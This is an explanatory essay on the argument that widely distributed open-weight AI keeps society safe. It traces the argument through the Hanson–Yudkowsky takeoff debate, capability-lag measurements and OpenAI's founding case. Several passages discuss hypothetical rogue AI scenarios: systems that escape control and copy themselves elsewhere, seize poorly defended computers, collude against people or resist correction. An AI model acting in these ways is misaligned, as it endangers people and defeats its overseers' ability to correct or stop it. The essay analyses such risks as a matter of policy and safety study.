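# The "good AI versus bad AI" defense of open-source AI, from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to 2026

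## The argument and its six premises

In January 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, summed up for TIME how society would cope with dangerous AI: "My good AI against your bad AI." The argument behind this phrase, called the policing argument here, is that powerful AI is safest when a great many people have it. Some people will use it to do harm, and some systems will go wrong by themselves, but the well-behaved AIs will stop the bad ones, much as police and armies deal with criminals and invaders. If that is right, wide distribution is itself a safety measure, and developers should let anyone download the AI they build.

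LeCun used the phrase twice in the interview, about two different dangers. He first applied it to "bad guys" who get hold of a powerful system, then extended it to AI that behaves badly "either by bad design or deliberately". A response that works well against criminals using AI they control may work poorly against AI that no one controls.

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the large AI companies were sending Washington competing plans for AI. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, they disagreed mainly about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

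### Open-weight and closed models

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output for a given input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. People can use a closed model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, only through its developer's service, for example a chatbot or a paid programming interface (API).

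*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their weights, training data and code and no limits on use. Most models called open-source fall short of the last level. Their developers publish the weights but not the training data, and some attach a restrictive license, as Meta does with Llama. "Open-source" is a loose name for such models, but that matters little here because the policing argument depends on the weights.

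A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm) or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its refusals, build it into an agent that acts on a computer by itself, and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. A website that hosts the model for download can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines.

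Supporters of open models accept that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. Nvidia's public letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes both points but argues that defenders will have capable models too.

### Misuse, misalignment and rogue AI

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm. The system does what its user asks, and the user is at fault. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* gives the example of an AI whose operators ask it to fix climate change. The AI designs a virus to kill much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were vague about what counts as harm.

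Misalignment can also be minor. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned, and the developer can retrain it. A rogue AI is a misaligned system acting outside human control, so nobody can retrain it or switch it off.

Bengio draws the line elsewhere, calling any autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity "potentially rogue", even one built for that purpose. That last case is borderline. It begins as misuse and becomes a rogue-AI problem if the builder can no longer call the system off, so a practical test is whether arresting the builder would stop it.

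The remaining term, "multipolar outcome", describes a world in which many AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. The alternative is a single dominant AI, meaning one system or project so far ahead that no combination of the others can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the extreme case a "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

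"Multipolar" can describe different kinds of world. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes an oligopoly, where a small number of AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number of them. Three or four companies with equally strong closed models would form an oligopoly, so a world could be multipolar without any published weights.

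### The premises

From LeCun's phrase to the conclusion that developers should publish their weights, the argument needs six things to be true.

1. No system gets so far ahead that the others cannot stop it. The AIs need not be equal. LeCun himself wants the good side to be in front. But if one bad system is stronger than all the rest together, their number is no help. How large a lead is too large depends on the speed of progress: six months may mean little while AI improves slowly and a great deal while it improves fast.

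2. Most capable AIs will be well behaved, and their flaws will not be shared. The part about shared flaws is easy to overlook, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Take ten AI guards, each of which fails on 1 percent of occasions. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.01 to the tenth power, or once in a hundred billion billion occasions. If all ten have the same flaw, they fail together once in a hundred.

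3. AIs will check each other instead of cooperating against people. An AI that serves its owner well must still notice another system's bad behavior and act on it. This can go wrong through collusion, which Bengio and colleagues define as secret cooperation toward shared goals, usually at someone else's expense. It can also go wrong without any pact, if two systems leave each other alone because neither has anything to gain from a fight.

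4. The defending side will have the computing power, the permission and the time to act. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, leaned on computing power in a 2024 letter, which Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes: if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can run them on more hardware than bad actors can. Permission is a separate matter. A bank's AI may trace an attack to a stranger's server and have no right to touch that server. And a defender who is strong and authorized still has to arrive before the damage is done.

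5. With comparable tools, defense can win. An attacker may need only one way in where the defender has to close them all, or a single repair may shut out every attacker at once. The name for this relation is the offense–defense balance: how much a defender must spend to offset a given spending by an attacker. Suppose that defenders need *k* dollars to cancel each dollar of attack. If attackers spend *A* and defenders spend *D*, the defense holds when *D* ≥ *kA*. Zuckerberg's point about hardware concerns the ratio of *D* to *A*. This premise concerns *k*, which may differ between software and biology.

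6. Publishing weights is what brings this about. Everything so far could be true in a world of closed models, with several companies of similar strength selling access to hospitals, banks and police forces. The case for publication has to show that free downloads improve on that world, by adding more to the defense than to the attack.

The last premise has a problem that is easy to miss in the slogan. Once a developer publishes a model, both sides have it. LeCun speaks of "smarter, good AIs", but a model that everyone can download doesn't make the good side's AI smarter than the bad side's, so the defenders' advantage has to come from something else. In Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, it comes from greater computing power and, in some cases, from more advanced models that only the defenders have. The second source depends on restricting access to those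 models.

The capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, also matters. If the lag is long, publishing models does not give the public AI as capable as the leading companies have, and a system that goes rogue inside one of them starts out ahead of the open models that are supposed to stop it.

Premises 1 to 5 together support the prediction that many good AIs will stop the bad ones. Premise 6 turns that prediction into advice about releasing models. Someone can believe the prediction and still oppose publishing the weights of the strongest systems.

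How firmly the premises must hold depends on what "stop" means. Police do not prevent every burglary, so LeCun's comparison does not imply that good AIs would prevent every attack. Catching many offenders and repairing most of the damage may be good enough for fraud or extortion, but catching the culprit after an engineered pandemic would help little. The argument therefore also assumes that society can survive and recover from whatever one bad AI can do before the others intervene.

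### The misuse version and the rogue-AI version

In the misuse version of the argument, a gang might download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and use it to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. The hospital would use a model of similar quality to try to find those weaknesses first. The Nvidia letter makes this version of the argument when it says that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

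The hospital's prospects depend mostly on premises 4 and 5. It needs the hardware, staff and authority to repair its systems before the gang gets in, and the repairs must be feasible and affordable. Premise 1 matters only in that the gang must not have a model far more capable than any the hospital can obtain. Premise 2 becomes the modest requirement that the hospital's AI do its job reliably and that most people with capable models not be criminals. Whether AIs would cooperate against people (premise 3) hardly matters, because the gang's attack doesn't require AIs to side with each other and can succeed even if every defending AI is perfectly loyal.

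Another of Bengio's examples illustrates the rogue-AI version. A military AI is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure and comes to treat people as obstacles to that goal. If it escaped its operators' control and copied itself onto machines elsewhere, there would be no gang to arrest. Other AIs would have to find the copies and shut them down, or help people do so.

In the rogue-AI version, the character of the defenders matters as much as their strength. If they were trained by the same methods as the rogue system, or are modified copies of the same weights, they may share the flaw that made it go wrong. Premise 2, in its full form, concerns this risk. If the defenders have acquired goals of their own, they may also gain more from cooperating with the rogue than from fighting it, a possibility that premise 3 rules out. The rogue-AI version still depends on the assumptions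 about relative strength, resources and the offense–defense balance, so it requires more than the misuse version does.

Success against human attackers would therefore be only partial evidence for the whole argument. A long run of victories over hackers with obedient models would provide considerable evidence about resources and the effort needed to defend software, but very little about whether AIs would act against one another when no human attacker was involved.

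The rogue-AI version has a serious point behind it. Bengio argues at length that somebody could build a rogue AI, on purpose or by mistake. But a rogue AI would cause a catastrophe only if every other AI, and everyone using them, failed to stop it, and the policing argument denies that they would all fail. LeCun also gave TIME a second argument, that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals. If true, this would make rogue systems rare.

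### Other cases for openness

People favor open weights for many reasons that have nothing to do with AIs stopping other AIs.

- Cost: an organization can build on a published model instead of training its own, which for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to Bengio and colleagues.
- Research access: outside scientists can take the model apart, repeat one another's experiments and look for flaws, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed might significantly hinder open science.
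- National independence: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by The State of AI that every country will build AI and that open models "enable sovereignty".
- Cultural diversity: LeCun expects AI assistants to mediate nearly everything people read, and wants a variety of them for the same reason that a society wants a varied press.
- Privacy: a user can run the model on a private machine and send no sensitive records to anyone.
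- Concentration of power: LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that control of information by a few companies with proprietary AI is a bigger danger than everything else.

A team adapting a model to a minority language benefits from the published weights whether or not any AI ever polices another. The argument against concentrated power is easier to confuse with the policing argument, since both are arguments for spreading AI widely, and Meta's essay combines them in the phrase "balance of power as the foundation of safety". But the two are separate, because a country could have forty competing AI companies, none of them able to dictate what its citizens read, and still have no AI capable of stopping a rogue one.

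## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over one dominant AI or many

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias arguing about whether one AI could get too far ahead for the others to stop, which is in effect a debate over premise 1. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, enormous leap in an AI's ability. Neither man was writing about open-source AI, and today's large language models did not exist.

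Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff can be fast or slow. It can also be local, with one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world, or spread out, with many projects and their customers speeding up together. Speed and location are separate questions, though people often conflate them. The policing argument can hold in a fast takeoff as long as it is spread out, because the AIs doing the policing speed up too.

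### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky's case rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. He and Hanson both tested the idea against the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with hypertext and video conferencing. The team meant to use these tools for thinking to build better tools, and so on. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without ever becoming dominant.

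Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's inventions added only a little to the team's ability to invent, because the inventing still happened in human brains that the tools did not improve. An AI that could improve its own thinking, he argued, would gain much more from each improvement and so be better at finding the next one.

He put this as a rule for turning one growth curve into another. If researchers of fixed ability would improve a technology *y* along the curve *y* = *f*(*t*), then when the technology does the research itself, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached, so *dy*/*dt* = *f*(*y*). Steady progress, *y* = *t*, becomes *dy*/*dt* = *y*, which is exponential growth. Quadratic progress, *y* = *t*², becomes *dy*/*dt* = *y*², whose solution, *y* = 1/(*C* − *t*), grows without limit as *t* approaches the constant *C*. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that the curve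 need not bend upward, and that with weak enough returns, a technology that did its own research would improve more slowly than one improved by the fixed researchers.

A strong self-improvement loop would make a takeoff fast but not necessarily local, since rival AIs could also be improving themselves or buying each other's improvements. Yudkowsky thought such trade unlikely. In 2008 no AI project could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into its own system. Each system had its own architecture, so two AIs that had learned to recognize apples would store that knowledge in forms useless to each other. He also pointed out that an AI could seize computing power by taking over badly defended machines on the internet, and could then defend them against later AIs.

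In Hanson's summary of this view, one AI could grow "within a few weeks" from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, before others could see the danger and destroy it. Well-behaved AIs would have no time to form a coalition, and perhaps nobody would know that one was needed.

### Hanson's case that leaders stay near the pack

Hanson had opened the exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to privately improve a set of tools that help improve one another, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could find was Engelbart, whose failure he explained differently from Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. Engelbart had the key insights but lacked the large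 community of people building and using such tools that the small ones usually come from.

Hanson then asked what determines how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. In *Friendliness Factors* he listed fifteen factors. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows when firms need supplies from each other, when information about their work leaks, and when they share standards, because a leaked design is worth more to a rival that builds things the same way. Hanson found the history of big innovations encouraging. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every other form, but farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursion, the factor he cared about most.

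Hanson responded on the question of trade in *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that every young technology comes in many incompatible styles, and that the academic AI projects of 2008 were at that stage. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards and reuse each other's work. He wrote that "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups" that share improvements. He hoped such a community might grow from Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers.

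By his December 7, 2008 post *Wrapping Up*, Hanson had narrowed the debate to the relative importance of architecture and content. Architecture is a system's basic design, its most important and least modular part, and content is everything that developers can add or swap piece by piece. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and most developers use a common architecture, the whole industry may grow very fast without any single project pulling far ahead. To do so, a project would need a long series of deep architectural insights, each making the system good enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), which Hanson thought "nowhere near enough" to take over the world. He saw no evidence that even twenty such insights remained to be found.

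Hanson took seriously the possibility that, within the next century, world economic growth would become a hundred or a thousand times faster over several years. At those rates, an economy that now doubles every 20 years would double every ten weeks or every week. He expected that growth to occur across the whole economy.

### Trade, shares and insurance

People who defend the policing argument can use Hanson's prediction that many AIs will stay roughly level. But he argued that trade, mutual dependence and shared law would keep them peaceful, not that good AIs would hunt down bad ones.

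One of Hanson's examples came from *Imperial*, a board game in which the players are bankers who lend to the nations fighting the First World War. A player whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson suggested that rival AI projects similarly buy shares in each other, so that each would profit if another won the race. He proposed liability to address the danger that an AI turns on its makers. He argued that people should be allowed to keep pit bulls only if they can pay for the injuries the dogs cause, and that AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they can cover the harm their systems might do. Insurers who feared large claims would test the systems and slow development down.

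The AIs themselves would have conflicts with one another and would need property rights and courts to settle them. An attack on humanity would threaten those same institutions. Hanson summarized this idea in the title of a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*.

Hanson's posts describe leaks and voluntary sharing as forces that limit how unequal the race becomes, but he did not recommend that developers publish their systems. The insurance rule fits badly with open-weight models, since it is hard to see how an insurer would price the harm from copies that strangers download and modify.

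Yudkowsky thought Hanson had defended the easier half of the claim, that AIs would stay level with each other. He replied that they might well do so while leaving people far behind, and that if they placed no value on human life, they would all gain by dropping the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" from their arrangements. Hanson answered that it would be hard for AIs to agree to exterminate people while preserving the institutions that protected everyone else.

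Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which danger mattered. Hanson distinguished the risk that one project wins the race and treats the losers badly from the risk that the AIs rebel against their creators. When asked which was his main concern, Yudkowsky chose the second without hesitation. He thought nobody yet knew the mathematics needed to keep an AI's values fixed while it rewrote itself, and that if nobody has it, "all good guys are helpless and the game is lost automatically." On that view, the number of competing projects hardly matters, because each would produce an AI with the wrong values. A spread-out takeoff would secure premise 1 but give no support to the premise that most capable AIs are well behaved.

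### From Jane Street to language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution, in which a modest change to an ape's brain produced a huge gain in power. Hanson again emphasized sharing, crediting much of that gain to culture, the ability to pass on what others have found out.

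LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the later rounds of the debate. In 2014 Hanson responded to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*, complaining that the book analyzed the consequences of a sudden local takeoff at length but gave little argument that one was likely. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that architecture matters more than content. The program had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and within days was beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that one board game shows little about how many parts a general intelligence needs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he still thought it too early to put much effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem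 better later.

The language models that followed did not fully match either man's picture. In 2008 Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI builder would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which fairly describes training on most of the text people have written. But in the same post he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which also comes close to describing that training. Cyc played almost no part in the models' development. Neural networks succeeded, though Yudkowsky recalled answering "I think emphatically not" when someone asked whether he was using them.

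Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about trade between AIs, the issue that matters most for premise 1. Developers settled on similar architectures and read each other's papers. An open-weight model is close to what Yudkowsky found hard to imagine: ready-made learned content that a stranger can build into a new system. Developers can even copy some of a closed model's ability by training on its answers, a method called distillation.

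### Why a constant lag settles nothing by itself

If followers stay a few months behind the leader, whether Hanson has won the debate depends on how large a gap in ability that delay creates. The numbers below illustrate this and are not a forecast.

Suppose first that AI ability doubles every 3 months and that a follower stays 6 months behind the leader. Six months is two doublings, so the follower always has a quarter of the leader's ability.

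Suppose instead that growth feeds on itself according to the equation from Yudkowsky's comment, *dy*/*dt* = *y*². Let the leader's ability be *x* = 1/(24 − *t*), with *t* in months, and the follower's 1/(30 − *t*). The follower again reaches each level exactly 6 months after the leader. The table scales both abilities so that the leader starts at 1.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage | Advantage if ability doubled every 3 months |
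|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 4 times |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 22 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 23 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 7 times | 4 times |

The self-feeding race is the closer of the two for 22 months, but judging it safer on those scores would be wrong for the last few weeks. If the abilities of different AIs simply added up, which is a generous assumption, two followers could outweigh the leader at month 12, but it would take eight at month 23.

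If *dy*/*dt* is proportional to *y* raised to some power *p*, a fixed lag in time means a constant advantage when *p* is 1, a growing one when *p* is above 1, and a shrinking one when *p* is below 1. Real growth can't follow the second curve all the way to month 24, where ability becomes infinite, because it would first run into limits on chips, electricity or experiments. The example also leaves out Hanson's leaks, which would let the follower catch up, and any secrecy, which would put it further behind. Still, knowing the lag in months isn't enough to decide between Hanson and Yudkowsky without also knowing whether *p* is above 1.

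A one-time speed-up also increases the leader's advantage. If doubling took 6 weeks instead of 3 months, the same 6-month lag would equal four doublings instead of two, and the leader's advantage would be sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

### How far behind the followers are

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions had turned out wrong. The leading model was supposed to improve itself and pull far ahead of the others. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff.

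Sacks's observation was accurate, and it counts against anyone who expected a single project to have pulled far ahead by then. It is weaker evidence about what comes next, because in Yudkowsky's scenario the leader pulls away once AI does much of the research on AI, and in 2025 people still did most of it. Many of the models in Sacks's cluster were also closed, so their similar performance showed that several companies could keep up with each other. The gap between those companies and everyone else has to be measured separately.

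The research group Epoch AI measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index that merges many benchmark results into one scale. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months. For each day of that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The test was lenient, since an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated estimates from resampled scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months.

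Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public benchmarks. And the leading companies don't always release their best models, so those models are missing from the comparison.

The lag also varies with the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on computer hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, on which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model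 has to break into step by step. On one network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months before it. AISI trusts the network results less because it has few such networks and cannot always tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

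In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, but AISI warned that this doesn't show open models will repeat the jumps on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

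By October a newer version, GLM-5.3, was the leading open-weight model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. This can't be read as a widening since July, because the two institutions use different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, put the lag in general capability at 4 to 8 months and found that it had narrowed over two years. The measurements range from about three to eight months and show no consistent trend.

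For a system that goes rogue inside a company, the time before release adds to the lag of open models. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and the best open-weight model takes four more months to match it, people relying on open models are seven months behind the system they may need to stop.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI

The best evidence on whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up, which the lag figures don't measure, comes from the leading companies. Most of it appeared in November and December 2026.

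METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, was given unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's main estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it.

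A second sign comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

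A sudden bend in one company's curve can come from catching up, without any self-feeding loop. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. The post treats this as the default explanation, and the timing fits, since OpenAI released the model that ended the two-year stall around March 2026, close to the bend.

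Two indices of overall capability show no break like the one in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they turn extra written output into better results. Epoch AI had earlier found that capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but one of its four measures fitted a straight line. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices tasks such as coding. A company could pull ahead at that stage without its loss curve showing it.

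Even a confirmed speed-up would leave the growth law open. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links. Better models have to supply more research labor, the extra labor has to speed up research as a whole without being held up by a shortage of computing power for experiments, and the extra research has to produce better models at a rate that doesn't fall too quickly. In the illustration, *p* is above 1 only if the three links together are strong enough to make each round come faster than the last. After METR's study, Davidson thought all three links were stronger than before, the first one much stronger. He still found a shortage of computing power for experiments plausible later on, and concluded that the outcome "still could go either way." Without any runaway loop, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

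The METR study also bears on Hanson's view of leaks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki disclosed OpenAI's loss curve, while admitting that it showed competitors where the company stood. Hanson had treated leaks as mostly happening without anyone deciding on them, but the leading companies now partly decide how much information gets out. A company that feared helping its rivals reach a dangerous loop would have a respectable reason to release less.

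### What each side can fairly claim

In the eighteen years since the debate, no project has gone from unnoticed to dominant, which Hanson's side can cite as evidence. The strongest models come from large, closely watched companies that spend enormous sums, and rivals match each advance within months, partly by copying. This counts against the version of Yudkowsky's story in which a small team's AI takes over within weeks of anyone noticing it. It does not show whether rivals will stay close when AI does nearly all of the research, because that has not happened yet.

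Yudkowsky's side can say that the self-improvement loop Hanson doubted has started, and that METR looked for something that would stop it and found nothing. It can't yet say that the takeoff is local. Anthropic and OpenAI both show signs of acceleration, and if several companies speed up together, the result is closer to Hanson's picture than to a single AI outgrowing the world. The leader's closest rivals, which also have closed models, would then be best placed to check a runaway system. Open-weight models would still be months behind, and those months would matter more than they do now.

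The growth example suggests tracking the gap in ability as well as the gap in time. The average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index was around 7 points in the study published in October 2025 and 8 points in the first five months of 2026. The 90 percent confidence interval for the later figure is 7 to 11, so the gap may have held steady or grown by half.

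## How the argument became a case for open-source AI

Hanson expected many AIs to stay roughly equal in capability because information leaks out and companies trade with each other. In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI set out to produce the same result by giving their work away.

### OpenAI's founding case

OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. The technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed them both, and the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted much of what they said in his Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk wanted AI to be widespread and thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said everyone would be able to use them, not just Google.

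Levy asked whether that would empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that people can keep a Dr. Evil in check because most people are good. He similarly expected "many, many AIs" to restrain the few people who misused the technology, and he thought this more likely than a future in which a single AI was far more powerful than everything else. He warned that nothing could counteract that single AI if it went "off the rails" or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

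Altman's answer was mostly a forecast. He said which of two futures was likelier and which was worse, but didn't explain what publication would add. Levy had asked only about misuse, and Altman added rogue AI in half a sentence, as if the same defense would obviously work against it. Musk supplied that explanation elsewhere in the interview, saying that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have an AI superpower.

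Their private plan was more cautious. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that became public years later. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In a June email he wrote that "the distributed version of the future" seemed the safest and that he expected an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. On November 20 he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Three weeks later he told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

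### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander published his reply six days after the launch. He imagined wealthy people in the 1920s who feared that the scarcity of uranium would let one country monopolize the atomic bomb. They invented a bomb that anyone could build from Model T parts, though a small mistake in building it would destroy a hemisphere. Then they mailed the instructions to every household.

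Alexander complained that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would use a superintelligent AI, as if using one were easy. He wrote that if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that was more control than anyone had a right to expect.

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two researchers. Dr. Good will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but open publication removes that advantage. Dr. Good works out the basic principles, publishes them and starts testing. Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the machine on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon an AI is running.

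Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. People would then have many roughly equal AIs and could adjust them until they cooperated well, and the main worry would be ownership. He doubted both conditions. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. As for control, Google Maps had tens of millions of users testing it and still occasionally sent drivers toward a cliff. Google could patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch.

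Alexander also asked what the founders were afraid of. He noted that Microsoft once seemed about to control computing until Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. To escape that, a company's AI would have to become able to defeat the US military before the government noticed. But if AI can improve that fast, publishing the research gives Dr. Evil the same opportunity. Alexander's argument implies that a monopoly is frightening enough to justify openness only if AI can improve that quickly, which is also when openness is most dangerous.

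That dilemma leaves out some cases that don't require a fast takeoff. A company could gain power over ten years by making itself indispensable to the government, or a government could be the monopolist. Alexander's story also requires a Dr. Good who is ahead and willing to wait, and Alexander suspected that there might not be one. People in the field had told him that competition was increasing, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people trying to get any safety work done. Secrecy protects very little if every leading project belongs to a Dr. Amoral.

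His Dr. Amoral also owns a supercomputer. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took up that point three months later in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, which few careless people have. Hibbard wanted open source for a different reason from Altman's. He hoped that if people could see how AI worked and what it was used for, public opinion would turn against big secret projects.

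### Bostrom on tighter races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the near-term effects of openness mostly good. He worried about the last stretch before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the leader.

In a close race, a developer can't pause for safety work without losing the lead. Bostrom supposed that making a finished AI controllable would take six more months. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but a rival who skips it would overtake a developer with only a month's lead. Safety methods that slow the AI down create the same problem. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can choose the safe one.

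The number of competitors matters too, because a single reckless team is enough. Suppose each team has an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead without the safety work. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three teams (1 − 0.9³) and 88 percent with twenty. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* set out one worry of the time, that OpenAI had already become another close competitor and was helping to create others that might care less about safety.

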